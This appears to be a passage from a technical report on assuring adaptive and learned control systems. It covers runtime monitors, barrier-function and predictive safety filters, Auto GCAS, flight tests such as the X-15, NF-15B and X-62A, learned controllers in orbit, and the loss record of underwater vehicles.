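The monitor's own data may be wrong, so the practice adds a component that rejects impossible values and compares independent measurements. Over a flat seabed, for instance, the altitude measured by sonar should fall as fast as the depth measured by the pressure sensor rises.

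The monitor, switch and backup must all meet the assurance level that the aircraft's safety assessment requires, but the complex controller does not have to. The evidence concerns those three components, so developers can change the complex controller after certification with little change to the approval. This is the main attraction for adaptive control. An appendix to the ASTM practice applies the method to a neural-network adaptive flight controller. But ASTM advises against using a monitor to make up for a poorly designed controller, and regulators decide for themselves how much credit to give a monitor.

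### A descent to the seabed

An underwater vehicle is descending at 1 metre per second. Its backup takes 2 seconds to react and can then slow the vehicle by 0.05 metres per second squared. For a speed *v*, a delay *τ* and a deceleration *a*, the distance the vehicle needs to stop is

vτ + v²/(2a) = 2 + 10 = 12 metres

The monitor must therefore act at least 12 metres above the seabed. If the true deceleration is only 0.04 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 14.5 metres to stop. A monitor set to 12 metres would work as designed, but the vehicle would still hit the seabed at about 0.45 metres per second.

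An underwater vehicle's deceleration depends on thrust, drag, buoyancy and the mass of water that moves with the vehicle. Xu and colleagues point out that how much control the vehicle has also depends on the state of the surrounding water. These uncertainties made an adaptive controller attractive. A simple backup contains fewer software faults, but its predicted stopping distance comes from the same uncertain model.

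The monitor's task is easier than the controller's because it requires only a lower limit on the deceleration. Engineers can measure the deceleration by braking far above the seabed, as in Saligrama's example, but the limit must still hold later in the dive. If they choose a cautious limit of 0.03, the monitor will act at 18.7 metres and interrupt many descents that would have ended safely. ASTM recommends considering the acceptable rate of false alarms when setting the threshold, and preventing chattering, in which control switches rapidly between the two controllers.

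### Control barrier functions

A safety filter can correct the complex controller's commands gradually instead of replacing them all at once. A common method uses a control barrier function *h*, which is positive when the vehicle is inside its limits and zero at the edge. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where *α* is a positive constant. The margin *h* may shrink, but only in proportion to what remains of it. With *α* = 0.1 per second, a margin of 10 metres can shrink by at most 1 metre per second, and a margin of 1 metre by at most 0.1. It follows that *h* never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), so a vehicle that starts inside its limits stays there. From the allowed commands, the filter chooses the one closest to what the complex controller requested.

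The hard part is choosing *h* so that an allowed command always exists. Altitude alone would not work for the descending vehicle, which could still be above the seabed but moving too fast to stop. Leaving out the reaction delay, a better choice is the altitude *z* minus the braking distance:

h = z − v²/(2a)

If the thrusters slow the vehicle at a rate *u*, then dh/dt = v(u/a − 1), and the filter's rule becomes

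u ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

With *a* = 0.05, *α* = 0.1 and a speed of 1 metre per second, the filter requires no braking at 20 metres or higher. At 15 metres it requires half the available deceleration, and at 10 metres all of it.

But if the true maximum deceleration is 0.04, full braking at 10 metres gives dh/dt = −0.2, while the rule requires at least zero. No available command satisfies the rule, so the guarantee no longer applies.

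### Predictive safety filters

A predictive filter checks whether the vehicle could still reach a safe state after carrying out the next command. At each step, it simulates the requested command followed by a recovery manoeuvre that ends in a state known to be safe. If the simulated vehicle stays within every limit, the filter allows the command and stores the manoeuvre. Otherwise it rejects the command and carries out the manoeuvre it stored in the previous step.

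Suppose the descending vehicle must stop at least 1 metre above the seabed. At an altitude of 14 metres, the controller commands another second of descent. That would take the vehicle to 13 metres, from where the backup could still stop it at 1 metre, so the filter allows the command. At 13 metres, the controller issues the same command. That would take the vehicle to 12 metres, from where the backup could stop it only at the seabed, so the filter blocks the command and starts the stored braking manoeuvre.

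As long as the model is accurate, this argument holds for any number of steps, because each approved command leaves the vehicle with a manoeuvre that still works. The filter can account for terrain and several actuator limits together, but it must finish calculating before the next command is due. It can also simulate the manoeuvre under many models instead of one, as Prajapat and colleagues' controller does for every model in its confidence band.

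### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a simple predictive protection system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters since 2014. It guards against pilots flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, which causes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The system uses navigation data, aircraft performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether a collision is imminent. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, although the pilot can override it. The ASTM practice includes ground collision avoidance as an example, and in its terms the pilot is the complex controller.

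Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credited it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots by about early 2019. One of the pilots was a student who had lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which also helped develop the system, counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of these fatal accidents.

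The saves are operational evidence, but there are few of them, and each depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. Even if the system had worked in all 12 emergencies it faced, we could be 95 percent confident only that it fails in fewer than about 22 percent of such emergencies. The 98 percent figure must therefore be based on more than the count of saves.

The system can also produce nuisance activations, in which it takes over when the aircraft was not going to crash. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, describes a design rule that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. This rule conflicts with leaving a generous margin. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses roughly 210 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up. Each extra second of margin would make the system activate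 another 125 metres higher, interrupting much of a fighter's normal low-level flying. Lockheed Martin does not give a count of nuisance activations alongside its count of saves, so its figures do not show how often the system interrupts safe flights.

*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that pilots generally received Auto-GCAS well and trusted it appropriately in its first year of service. It also found that a display cue that anticipates an activation could change how they fly. A controller that keeps learning while a monitor protects it might change its behaviour too. If the monitor prevents every crash and training does not penalise the monitor's interventions, nothing in the training will steer the controller away from the limit.

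Auto GCAS also depends on its inputs. AFRL explains that it relies on GPS and the terrain database, so it could miss an obstacle that is not in the database. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor in Taiwan adds that the system cannot act if the mission computer that supplies its data fails. Other problems have emerged in service, and Edwards AFB reports that a squadron there tests fixes for them. The US Navy will nonetheless begin fitting the system to Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

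Auto GCAS's engineers know very well how an undamaged F-16 rolls and pulls up, so the model behind the system's recovery manoeuvre is unusually trustworthy, an advantage that few adaptive controllers share.

### Learning the safety margin in flight

When engineers do not have such a model, the filter could learn one during operation. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neural Barriers* on a 38-gram quadrotor flying in wind from three fans. A neural network estimated the difference between the drone's simple model and its measured motion, and was retrained on recent flight data about twice a second. A separate calculation, called conformal prediction, set the margin for error at a limit that a chosen share of the network's recent prediction errors, here 90 percent, did not exceed. The safety filter then required its inequality to hold for every force within that limit.

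The barrier function *h* was the squared distance from an obstacle's centre minus the square of the minimum distance. A drone's thrust affects this function only through its second derivative, so Pan and colleagues applied the barrier rule twice. With two positive constants *γ*₁ and *γ*₂, this gives

d²h/dt² + (γ₁ + γ₂)·dh/dt + γ₁γ₂h ≥ 0

In simulation, none of the versions of Neural Barriers broke the distance limit. In the physical tests, the drone flew a figure of eight whose path passed too close to two obstacles, in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. The filter was supposed to keep it at least 1 metre from their centres. These are the averages of five trials:

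| Filter | Share of time closer than the limit | Average distance outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Robust filter without a learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Two earlier adaptive filters | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Neural Barriers, first trained on 4 seconds of flight | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural Barriers, first trained on 20 seconds of flight | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural Barriers, pre-trained on one 150-second flight | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
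| Neural Barriers, pre-trained on two such flights | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

Neural Barriers was much safer than the earlier adaptive filters and let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the robust filter did. But it broke the limit at least six times as much as the robust filter. In a 150-second flight, 1.43 percent is about 2 seconds. The deepest intrusion averaged about 12 centimetres for the version that began learning after 4 seconds, and less than 1 centimetre for the one that waited for 20 seconds of data. With only five trials of each, the differences between the learned versions may be partly due to chance.

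These violations conflict with the abstract's claim that the method "guarantees safety at all time", although Pan and colleagues qualify the guarantee with a probability bound. A 90 percent limit on the model's error can be exceeded one time in ten, and it applies to individual moments, not a whole flight. The physical tests also used an approximate error limit calculated from noisy estimates of the drone's motion.

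Pan and colleagues also derive a stricter limit, which gives a better-supported guarantee but requires the designer to know how abruptly the unknown force can change. In a simulation with one obstacle and a varying force, the stricter limit increased the average distance of the version that learns in flight from 0.36 to 2.62 metres. The robust filter without learning averaged 1.59 metres, so in that test the stricter limit more than cancelled the benefit of learning.

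With this approach, the descending vehicle would also lack excitation, because a steady descent provides no data on its maximum deceleration. It would have to brake deliberately from time to time to keep its estimate of that limit current.

### Where the vehicle goes next

A backup needs to bring the vehicle to a state it can stay in while operators or software find the fault. ASTM allows the backup to stay in control indefinitely if it cannot return the vehicle to normal operation. How long the vehicle can stay in that state depends on its surroundings.

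An aeroplane can fly level at a safe height, but it has to land before it runs out of fuel, and landing requires working navigation and a suitable place. A small drone can land almost anywhere or switch off its motors, but neither is acceptable above a crowd.

A spacecraft usually has more time, because it stays in orbit without any control. In safe mode it switches off equipment it does not need, turns its solar panels toward the Sun and waits for instructions. This requires enough attitude control to find the Sun and enough battery power to last until it does. Safe mode does not help a spacecraft that is braking into orbit around another planet or descending to the surface. The spacecraft will fly past the planet or crash if its engine stops while it waits for instructions.

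Many underwater vehicles can drop a weight and float to the surface. This fallback needs neither thrusters nor navigation, and an electromagnetic release can drop the weight automatically when the power fails. A vehicle rising from 6,000 metres at 1 metre per second takes 100 minutes to surface. A current of 0.2 metres per second would carry it about 1.2 kilometres in that time, but at the surface it can find its position by GPS and radio the ship.

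Under ice, where operators have already lost vehicles, dropping a weight to surface leaves the vehicle pressed against the underside of the ice. It cannot use GPS or radio there, and the nearest opening may be many kilometres away. It also cannot recover the weight, so its thrusters may be too weak to take it back down. An under-ice vehicle therefore needs a backup that can hold its depth or return along a known route. Both options depend on power, thrusters and navigation, and a failure in any of these may have caused the emergency.

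### When the backup cannot control the vehicle

Damage creates the worst conflict between adaptation and a fixed backup. In the roll-rate example used earlier, the aircraft obeys dx/dt = ax + u, and the engineer expects *a* to lie between −1 and 1. A backup with the fixed feedback u = −4x is stable throughout this range, with room to spare. Now suppose damage to a wing changes *a* to 6. An adaptive controller that survives the change and learns to apply u = −9x gives

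dx/dt = 6x − 9x = −3x

so any disturbance dies away. If the monitor hands control to the backup, the equation becomes

dx/dt = 6x − 4x = 2x

and the roll rate doubles about every third of a second. The monitor would have taken control from the only controller that could still fly the aircraft.

A monitor that compares the two controllers' commands is especially likely to make this mistake. The adaptive controller commands more than twice as much correction as the backup, which would register as a fault on a monitor designed for the undamaged aircraft. A monitor that checks only the roll rate might leave the adaptive controller in charge until a strong gust pushed the roll rate past the threshold, and then switch during the gust, which is the worst time to do so.

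ASTM's definition of coverage excludes such a case because nobody has shown that the backup works with *a* = 6. The exclusion correctly limits the safety claim, but it does not specify what the monitor should do once the damage has happened. Designers can add backups for particular kinds of damage, although Rushby doubts that anyone can specify the damage in advance. They can also have the monitor check the backup against the adaptive controller's latest estimate of *a* before switching. That estimate would show that the backup is unstable, but the monitor would then depend on the unverified component it was supposed to guard against.

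## Tests in flight and in orbit

Slow actuators, excessive gains and badly timed handovers have all caused problems in real flights. All three occurred together on the X-15, a rocket-powered aircraft that flew between 1959 and 1968. Its adaptive controller worked well on most of the 65 flights that used it, but contributed to the destruction of the aircraft on the last one.

### A controller at the edge of instability

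A B-52 released the X-15 at about 14 kilometres. The X-15 could then climb to 108 kilometres, where the air is too thin for control surfaces to work, so the pilot had to steer with small thrusters. A few minutes later, the aircraft was back in dense air and the pilot had to use the control surfaces again. On two of the three X-15s, pilots selected the gains themselves. The third had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

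NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 worked. The system raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability. Its gain changer measured the oscillation and lowered the gain if the oscillation exceeded a preset size. When control surfaces become ten times as effective, the highest stable gain falls to about a tenth of its former value, so the MH-96 could find a suitable gain without measuring airspeed or air density. The small oscillation also supplied the excitation that an adaptive controller needs. But the design kept the aircraft close to instability, and the gain changed throughout every flight.

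The MH-96 first flew in December 1961. After seven acceptance flights, nine pilots used it on another 58. Considerable changes to the aircraft did not affect its handling with the MH-96. Technicians added and removed wing-tip pods, and once coated one side of the horizontal tail with about a centimetre of experimental heat-resistant material. The MH-96 was most useful during re-entry, when it damped the aircraft's oscillations before the deceleration built up. The fixed-gain aircraft was often still oscillating when the forces on the pilot began to rise. In denser air, pilots rated the two kinds of controller about equally, because both provided enough damping.

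The MH-96 also removed cues that pilots relied on. An ordinary aircraft drops its nose as it slows, so a pilot about to land has to pull back on the stick. The MH-96 held the nose where it was, and pilots sometimes had to push the stick forward instead, which felt unnatural. Some set a nose-down trim before landing to restore the familiar feel. Thompson and Welsh note in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that nobody seriously tried to optimise the system's performance, so these flights do not show the best that such a controller could have done.

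### Warnings before the accident

Serious problems had appeared before the first flight, when engineers connected the real electronics to a full-size model of the control system. The linkages had more slack than those of the F-101 fighter that had carried an earlier version. The gain rose to its maximum at high altitude because the control surfaces had almost no effect there. As the simulated aircraft descended, that gain became far too high, but the slack hid the instability until a disturbance was large enough to move the linkages through it. The loop then began to shake the pilot's stick. Engineers slowed the servos and made the gain fall faster, which nearly eliminated the shaking, but in real descents the gain still stayed at its maximum for too long.

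The X-15 briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights. It used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and a pitch command could use up all their movement. In one incident, the pilot had commanded only modest pitch, together with some roll. The gain was already far too high, so the surfaces reached their maximum speed and lagged behind the commands. The signals also reached their electrical limits, which masked the oscillation that the gain changer was supposed to measure. As a result, the gain changer raised the gain further when it should have lowered it.

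These two incidents were more informative than the number of flights without an accident, because they revealed one way the aircraft could be lost. Sixty-four flights without a loss give 95 percent confidence only that the probability of a loss is below about 4.6 percent per flight.

Pilots generally did not notice when an electronic component failed in flight, because the duplicate channels and automatic gain adjustment made up for it. That kept the aircraft flying, but it could leave a pilot unaware that there was less protection against another failure.

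### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was running several experiments during the aircraft's last flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight from radio calls and flight data in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after release, the motor of a wing-tip probe began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for the computer and instruments. He then rocked the wings for an experiment, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. Soon afterwards he reported losing the pitch and roll dampers, which suppress oscillations.

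Just after the top of the climb, Adams switched to manual control of the thrusters but did not correct the drift. About a minute later he reported that he was in a spin. After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive, at 4.7 times the speed of sound according to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth between their limits, at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. After another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up, and Adams was killed.

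Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance set off the accident. The probe was flying at high altitude for the first time, and management had not required environmental tests of experimental equipment it did not consider critical to flight. Ground controllers could see that the telemetry had become erratic and that its altitude and speed did not match the radar, but they kept telling Adams that he was in good shape. Barshi and colleagues believe that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction.

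The cockpit display made matters worse. One attitude instrument had both a normal mode and a rarely used precision mode, and the evidence suggests that Adams responded to the precision display as if it were the normal one. He also had no reliable backup instrument at that altitude.

Some accounts, including the accident board's report, suggest that Adams was susceptible to spatial disorientation. Barshi and colleagues call this speculation. They find no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. That finding does not cover the minute before the spin, but his extremely high workload and unreliable information can explain his mistakes without disorientation.

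The MH-96 appears to have contributed to the accident through both low and high gain. Electrical noise could lower its gain, and NASA describes a case in which this made the controller so ineffective that the pilot switched to manual thrusters. After the spin, the gain was too high, and the resulting oscillation produced the forces that broke up the aircraft. Engineers knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams was supposed to disengage it when he took manual control, and Barshi and colleagues think that doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation. The adaptive controller removed whatever chance Adams had of recovering from the dive, although it did not start the accident.

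*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. But few crewed vehicles have carried such a controller, so a single fatal accident does not show that the risk is low.

### A neural network in an F-15

In 2006 NASA began testing a neural network that learned in flight. The aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 with canards, two extra surfaces ahead of the wings. A conventional controller flew it, and the network added corrections when the aircraft's response differed from a reference model's. The network had only 23 adjustable weights across pitch, roll and yaw, which it updated 80 times a second. Each correction was a weighted sum of signals such as the angle of attack, so the design was closer to classical adaptive control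 than to a modern deep network.

The main test simulated a jammed tail surface. The F-15 has a movable surface on each side of its tail, and the software held the left one still. A pitch command then produced only half the intended pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. Two pilots tried to hold formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent to 10 for uncontrollable. A 7 means that the pilot cannot perform the task adequately even with the greatest tolerable effort. With no fault, both pilots gave precise tracking a 2. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report these ratings with the fault:

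| Position of the jammed surface | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, with adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but pilot B twice experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll. In such an oscillation, the pilot's corrections come too late and reinforce the motion they are meant to stop. Pilot A flew the same task without any roll oscillation.

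The pilots were also adapting, which was part of the difficulty. Pilot A's rating for flying without the network improved from 5 to 3 between two test dates, although the fault was the same. Both pilots had learned to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll, apparently without realising it. This mixed the pitch and roll signals from which the network learned. Comparing ratings from before and after the network adapts therefore also captures the effect of the pilot's practice, and the pilot's learning and the network's can interfere with each other.

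Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a linear model of the aircraft and found that the roll oscillation was largely caused by a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch controller. Strengthening a weight in the roll network would have restored a normal response, but a dead zone kept that weight from changing. Engineers had set the dead zones at 120 percent of the errors they saw in simulated flights of a healthy aircraft, and the roll errors during the oscillation stayed below that threshold.

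### Repairing the network

Delay was another cause. The network's corrections took four or five computer cycles, or 50 to 63 milliseconds, to reach the flight computer. Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that this delay produced errors that adaptation could not remove. The weights kept growing in response, which increased the effective gain, enlarged the oscillations and made the weights grow even faster. One of the network's inputs was calculated from the same error that drove learning, so small errors could push that input's weight steadily in one direction.

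The engineers replaced the inputs that caused this, gave each axis a single dead zone, slowed learning during large commands and made the weights decay gradually. In comparable rolling manoeuvres with the jammed surface, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, no lower with the old network and about 7 with the new one. Average ratings for precise formation flying were 4 without adaptation, 5 with the old network and 3 with the new one.

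The 5 is the average of pilot A's 3 and pilot B's 7 in the earlier tests, so it matches neither pilot's rating. Burken and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive rating would need more data, but the lower tracking errors suggest that the redesign helped with this fault. The original network had a Lyapunov stability proof, which showed that its tracking error and weights would stay bounded, but this was not enough to prevent oscillations that a pilot found unacceptable.

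### Better margins and weights that kept changing

Adaptation worked much better against a fault that made the F-15 less stable in pitch. The aircraft's computer normally moved the canards in response to the angle of attack, and the test team changed the strength of that response through a number called the canard multiplier. A value of 1 left the aircraft unchanged, and more negative values made it less stable. The team tried each setting without adaptation before switching the network on. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, gives these phase margins:

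| Canard multiplier | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 12° | Not yet flown |

The loop also needed a minimum gain to keep the destabilised aircraft under control. At a multiplier of −1.5, an 18 percent drop in gain would have made the loop unstable without adaptation, but with adaptation it could tolerate a drop of about 44 percent.

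These margins describe the aircraft with the weights held at their average values during a test, but in flight the weights kept changing. The margins came from a frequency sweep, in which the pilot moves the stick back and forth faster and faster. No aircraft can follow the fastest part of a sweep, and the network adjusted its weights to correct the resulting error. When the team repeated the sweep at −1.5, one weight reached its limit and the loop gain rose again. Bosworth warns that further increases could eventually excite vibrations in the airframe. The network measured tracking error but not the stability margin, so it could improve tracking by reducing that margin. A pilot would not normally fly such a sweep, but a gust or an evasive manoeuvre might have a similar effect.

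### Protecting the F-15

The network ran on a single research computer with no duplicate, while the flight-control system had four channels, so safety monitors in the flight-control computers could disconnect the network and return the aircraft to its conventional controller. Larson, Burken and colleagues describe in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* how the first monitor failed during development. Engineers simulated a network fault that suddenly commanded full pitch-up. The monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the monitor never triggered because the sideways acceleration did not reach its threshold.

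A new component called a floating limiter reduced the peak acceleration in the pitch test to about 2.3 g. The first monitor had reacted to the acceleration already reached, without accounting for how much further the acceleration would rise.

Engineers could also change the network's gains, dead zones and limits between flights by loading a new configuration file, without issuing new software. This made testing faster, but it meant the controller could differ between flights that used the same software.

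### Simple adaptive laws and L1 control

NASA next tested adaptive controllers on a full-size F/A-18 fighter. Less, a NASA test pilot, describes the safety precautions and the lessons his team learned from those flights. The researchers added three adaptive designs of increasing complexity to the same conventional controller. The simplest changed only one parameter in pitch and one in roll in flight. Two pilots compared all three with the non-adaptive controller under simulated damage, using precision tasks chosen to expose conflicts between pilot and controller. Such a comparison can show whether a more complicated update law is worth the extra effort of analysing it.

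L1 adaptive control flew on NASA's AirSTAR, a remotely piloted 5.5 percent scale model of an airliner. In tests in 2010 and 2011, the controller used the same design parameters for ordinary flight and for flight near and beyond the stall, and its disturbance estimate changed continuously. The team also simulated losses of stability. Engineers can take risks with a small model that nobody would take with an airliner, but the model moves faster. If its mass is distributed so that its motion matches the full-size aircraft's, that motion is 1/√0.055, or about 4.3, times as fast. A delay of 20 milliseconds on the model therefore corresponds to about 85 milliseconds on the airliner.

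Piloted tests followed on a Learjet operated by the research company Calspan. The jet's computer can make it handle like a different or damaged aircraft, and a safety pilot can disconnect the experiment. The developers of L1 control reported more consistent handling across various simulated faults. These flights are good evidence that an L1 controller can work on a piloted aircraft, but they do not settle whether the method's success comes from the PI controller it resembles, as Ortega and Panteley argue. Settling this would require pilots to also fly the equivalent fixed PI controller under the same faults, without knowing which controller was active.

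### Learned agents in fighters

The controllers on these aircraft adjusted a limited number of parameters. The reinforcement-learning controller on the Cessna Citation instead learned from scratch in flight. Learned controllers for air combat are usually trained on the ground.

The best-known example is the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force began flying it with agents trained by machine learning in December 2022. In September 2023 an agent flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, though officials declined to say which side won. The aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at combined speeds of around 1,900 kilometres an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take control, but DARPA says they did not need to during the dogfights.

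The agents learned in simulation, not during the flights, but engineers revised the software between flights. DARPA reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. This shows that a test team can modify and recheck a learned controller quickly. But the flights did not all test the same controller, so the formula for failure-free testing cannot be applied to the 21 flights as a group. Without a full record of safety-pilot interventions and near misses, outsiders also cannot tell how close any agent came to a dangerous error.

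Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested a learned agent called Centaur in three flights of a Gripen E fighter with a safety pilot aboard. On the last flight, Centaur faced a real Gripen D. The agent practised combat beyond visual range, which depends more on tactics than on rapid control of the aircraft near its limits, so success at this task is only limited evidence about low-level control.

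### Learned controllers in orbit

On 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory used reinforcement learning to control Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that uses electric fans to fly inside the International Space Station. The laboratory believes this was the first use of the method to control a free-flying robot in space. The controller learned in simulation to reach varied target positions and orientations, with the robot's mass distributed differently in each run. It did not learn during the test.

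Such an experiment carries little risk in the station's cabin, because the robot is slow and light and astronauts can retrieve it. The cabin also provides real weightlessness, which a laboratory on the ground can only imitate. A spacecraft approaching another satellite outside would have no air to push against and no one nearby to retrieve it.

On 30 October 2025, the University of Würzburg tested a learned controller in orbit on InnoCube, its shoebox-sized satellite. The satellite turned to a target orientation during the test, which lasted about nine minutes. A neural network set the speeds of its reaction wheels, which turn the satellite one way by spinning the other way. The network had learned entirely in simulation, and its weights stayed fixed in orbit. The team later repeated the experiment with further manoeuvres and compared the network with the satellite's conventional controller.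 It also found differences between the simulated satellite and the real one, so the repeated manoeuvres tested the network under conditions that differed from its training.

Pointing a satellite is a comparatively safe first test. If the network had turned InnoCube the wrong way, the satellite would have stayed in orbit and the conventional controller could probably have turned it back. If a network controlling a landing engine failed, there would be no second attempt. No learning took place in orbit, so the Würzburg flights provide no evidence about it.

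### What a short campaign can reveal

A severe instability usually appears quickly once a test excites it. A disturbance that doubles every half second grows about a thousandfold in five seconds. A few flights can also reveal delays, actuator limits and poor handling, because these affect almost every manoeuvre. On the F-15, just two pilots found an oscillation that the engineers' stability proof had not ruled out.

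Most of the comparison flights for the F-15's redesigned network began at about 20,000 feet and 0.7 times the speed of sound, so they provide little evidence about how it would handle a jammed surface during landing. The order of manoeuvres also matters for a controller that keeps learning, because different orders could leave the network with different weights. Bosworth's team flew seven groups of manoeuvres in a fixed order, one of 5,040 possible, before calculating the margins.

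Rare combinations of faults are harder to find. If a controller fault, an instrument fault and a pilot error each occurred independently on one flight in 50, all three would occur together on one flight in 125,000. They were not independent on the last flight of the X-15-3, because the arcing probe disturbed the controller and the instruments at the same time and added to the pilot's workload, which made pilot error more likely.

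Test teams can make rare conditions occur more often by injecting faults, as NASA did on the F-15, but they can inject only the faults they have thought of. The X-15 programme could have looked for the probe's electrical fault without another flight by running the motor in a vacuum chamber at the air pressure found at altitude.

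## Sea trials and loss records of underwater vehicles

Investigators of the X-15 accident had radio calls and flight data. An underwater vehicle usually stores its records on board, so most of the evidence is lost when the vehicle disappears. Operators therefore estimate the risk of loss largely from faults in vehicles that returned.

### Working out of contact

A submerged vehicle cannot receive satellite signals, so it must work out its position from its own speed and heading. It can measure speed with a Doppler sonar, which bounces sound off the seabed and detects the change in frequency. A heading error of half a degree puts the vehicle about 520 metres off course after 60 kilometres. Where the seabed is out of range, the vehicle can measure only its speed through the water, and an undetected current of 0.1 metres per second carries it 3.6 kilometres in ten hours. Under ice, it cannot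 surface to correct the error with GPS.

Autosub3, an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) that the UK's National Oceanography Centre designed and operates for research, has a range of 400 kilometres. *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008) reports that the vehicle's acoustic link carried digital data over only about 500 metres. For most of a long mission, therefore, nobody on the ship can tell whether the controller is working.

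Small changes in water density have large effects on a heavy vehicle. If a neutrally buoyant vehicle as heavy as Autosub3, which weighs 3.6 tonnes, enters water that is 1 kilogram per cubic metre (about 0.1 percent) less dense, it becomes 3.5 kilograms too heavy. It must then tilt its control surfaces to hold its depth, which increases drag and uses more battery power. Xu and colleagues describe how such effects build on each other: poor sensor readings lead to a badly planned route, the route requires more energy or brings the vehicle closer to instability, and the resulting motion makes the position estimate worse.

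Whether a fault ends in a loss depends largely on what is above the vehicle. An ice shelf, the floating edge of an ice sheet, is typically about 180 metres thick at its seaward end. Brito and colleagues think a remotely operated vehicle might retrieve a stranded vehicle from a few hundred metres in from that edge. Farther in, a team would have to drill through the ice with hot water, which is very expensive and requires knowing the vehicle's position accurately.

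### Vehicles that did not return

Autosub2, the predecessor of Autosub3, disappeared on 16 February 2005 beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the edge of the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007). The board of inquiry could not examine the vehicle. In *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, Strutt (2006) attributes the loss to a technical failure and considers a loss of power and an abort command equally likely explanations.

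An abort command is meant to protect the vehicle by making it stop its mission and surface. Under an ice shelf, however, surfacing traps the vehicle against the ice, as dropping ballast would. An abort may therefore have caused the loss of Autosub2.

The inquiry board also estimated a 52 percent probability that the original fault came from manufacturing and assembly, 25 percent from maintenance, 14 percent from design, 7 percent from operations and 1 percent from external factors. These figures are the board's judgements, not frequencies from a set of losses. Based on them, the board recommended special attention to electrical connectors and cable harnesses.

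Three other well-known research vehicles have disappeared since then:

| Vehicle | Loss | Probable cause | Evidence about the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autosub2 | 2005, under the Fimbulisen | Abort command or loss of power | None that the control law failed |
| ABE | 2010, off Chile, on its 222nd dive | Implosion of a glass flotation sphere | None that the control law failed |
| Nereus | 2014, Kermadec Trench, at about 9,900 metres | Implosion under pressure | None that the control law failed |
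| Ran | 2024, under the Dotson ice shelf, Antarctica | Unknown | None either way |

ABE and Nereus belonged to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the United States. Debris from Nereus floated to the surface, which supports the view that it imploded. Ran, which belonged to the University of Gothenburg, failed to arrive at its meeting point. Two years earlier it had travelled more than 1,000 kilometres under the same ice shelf. A navigation error, a power failure, a collision or an unstable controller could each explain its disappearance.

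The loss record shows that a better controller would probably not have saved ABE or Nereus. This does not establish that control laws are safe, because investigators can confirm an implosion that leaves debris more easily than an oscillation that leaves nothing.

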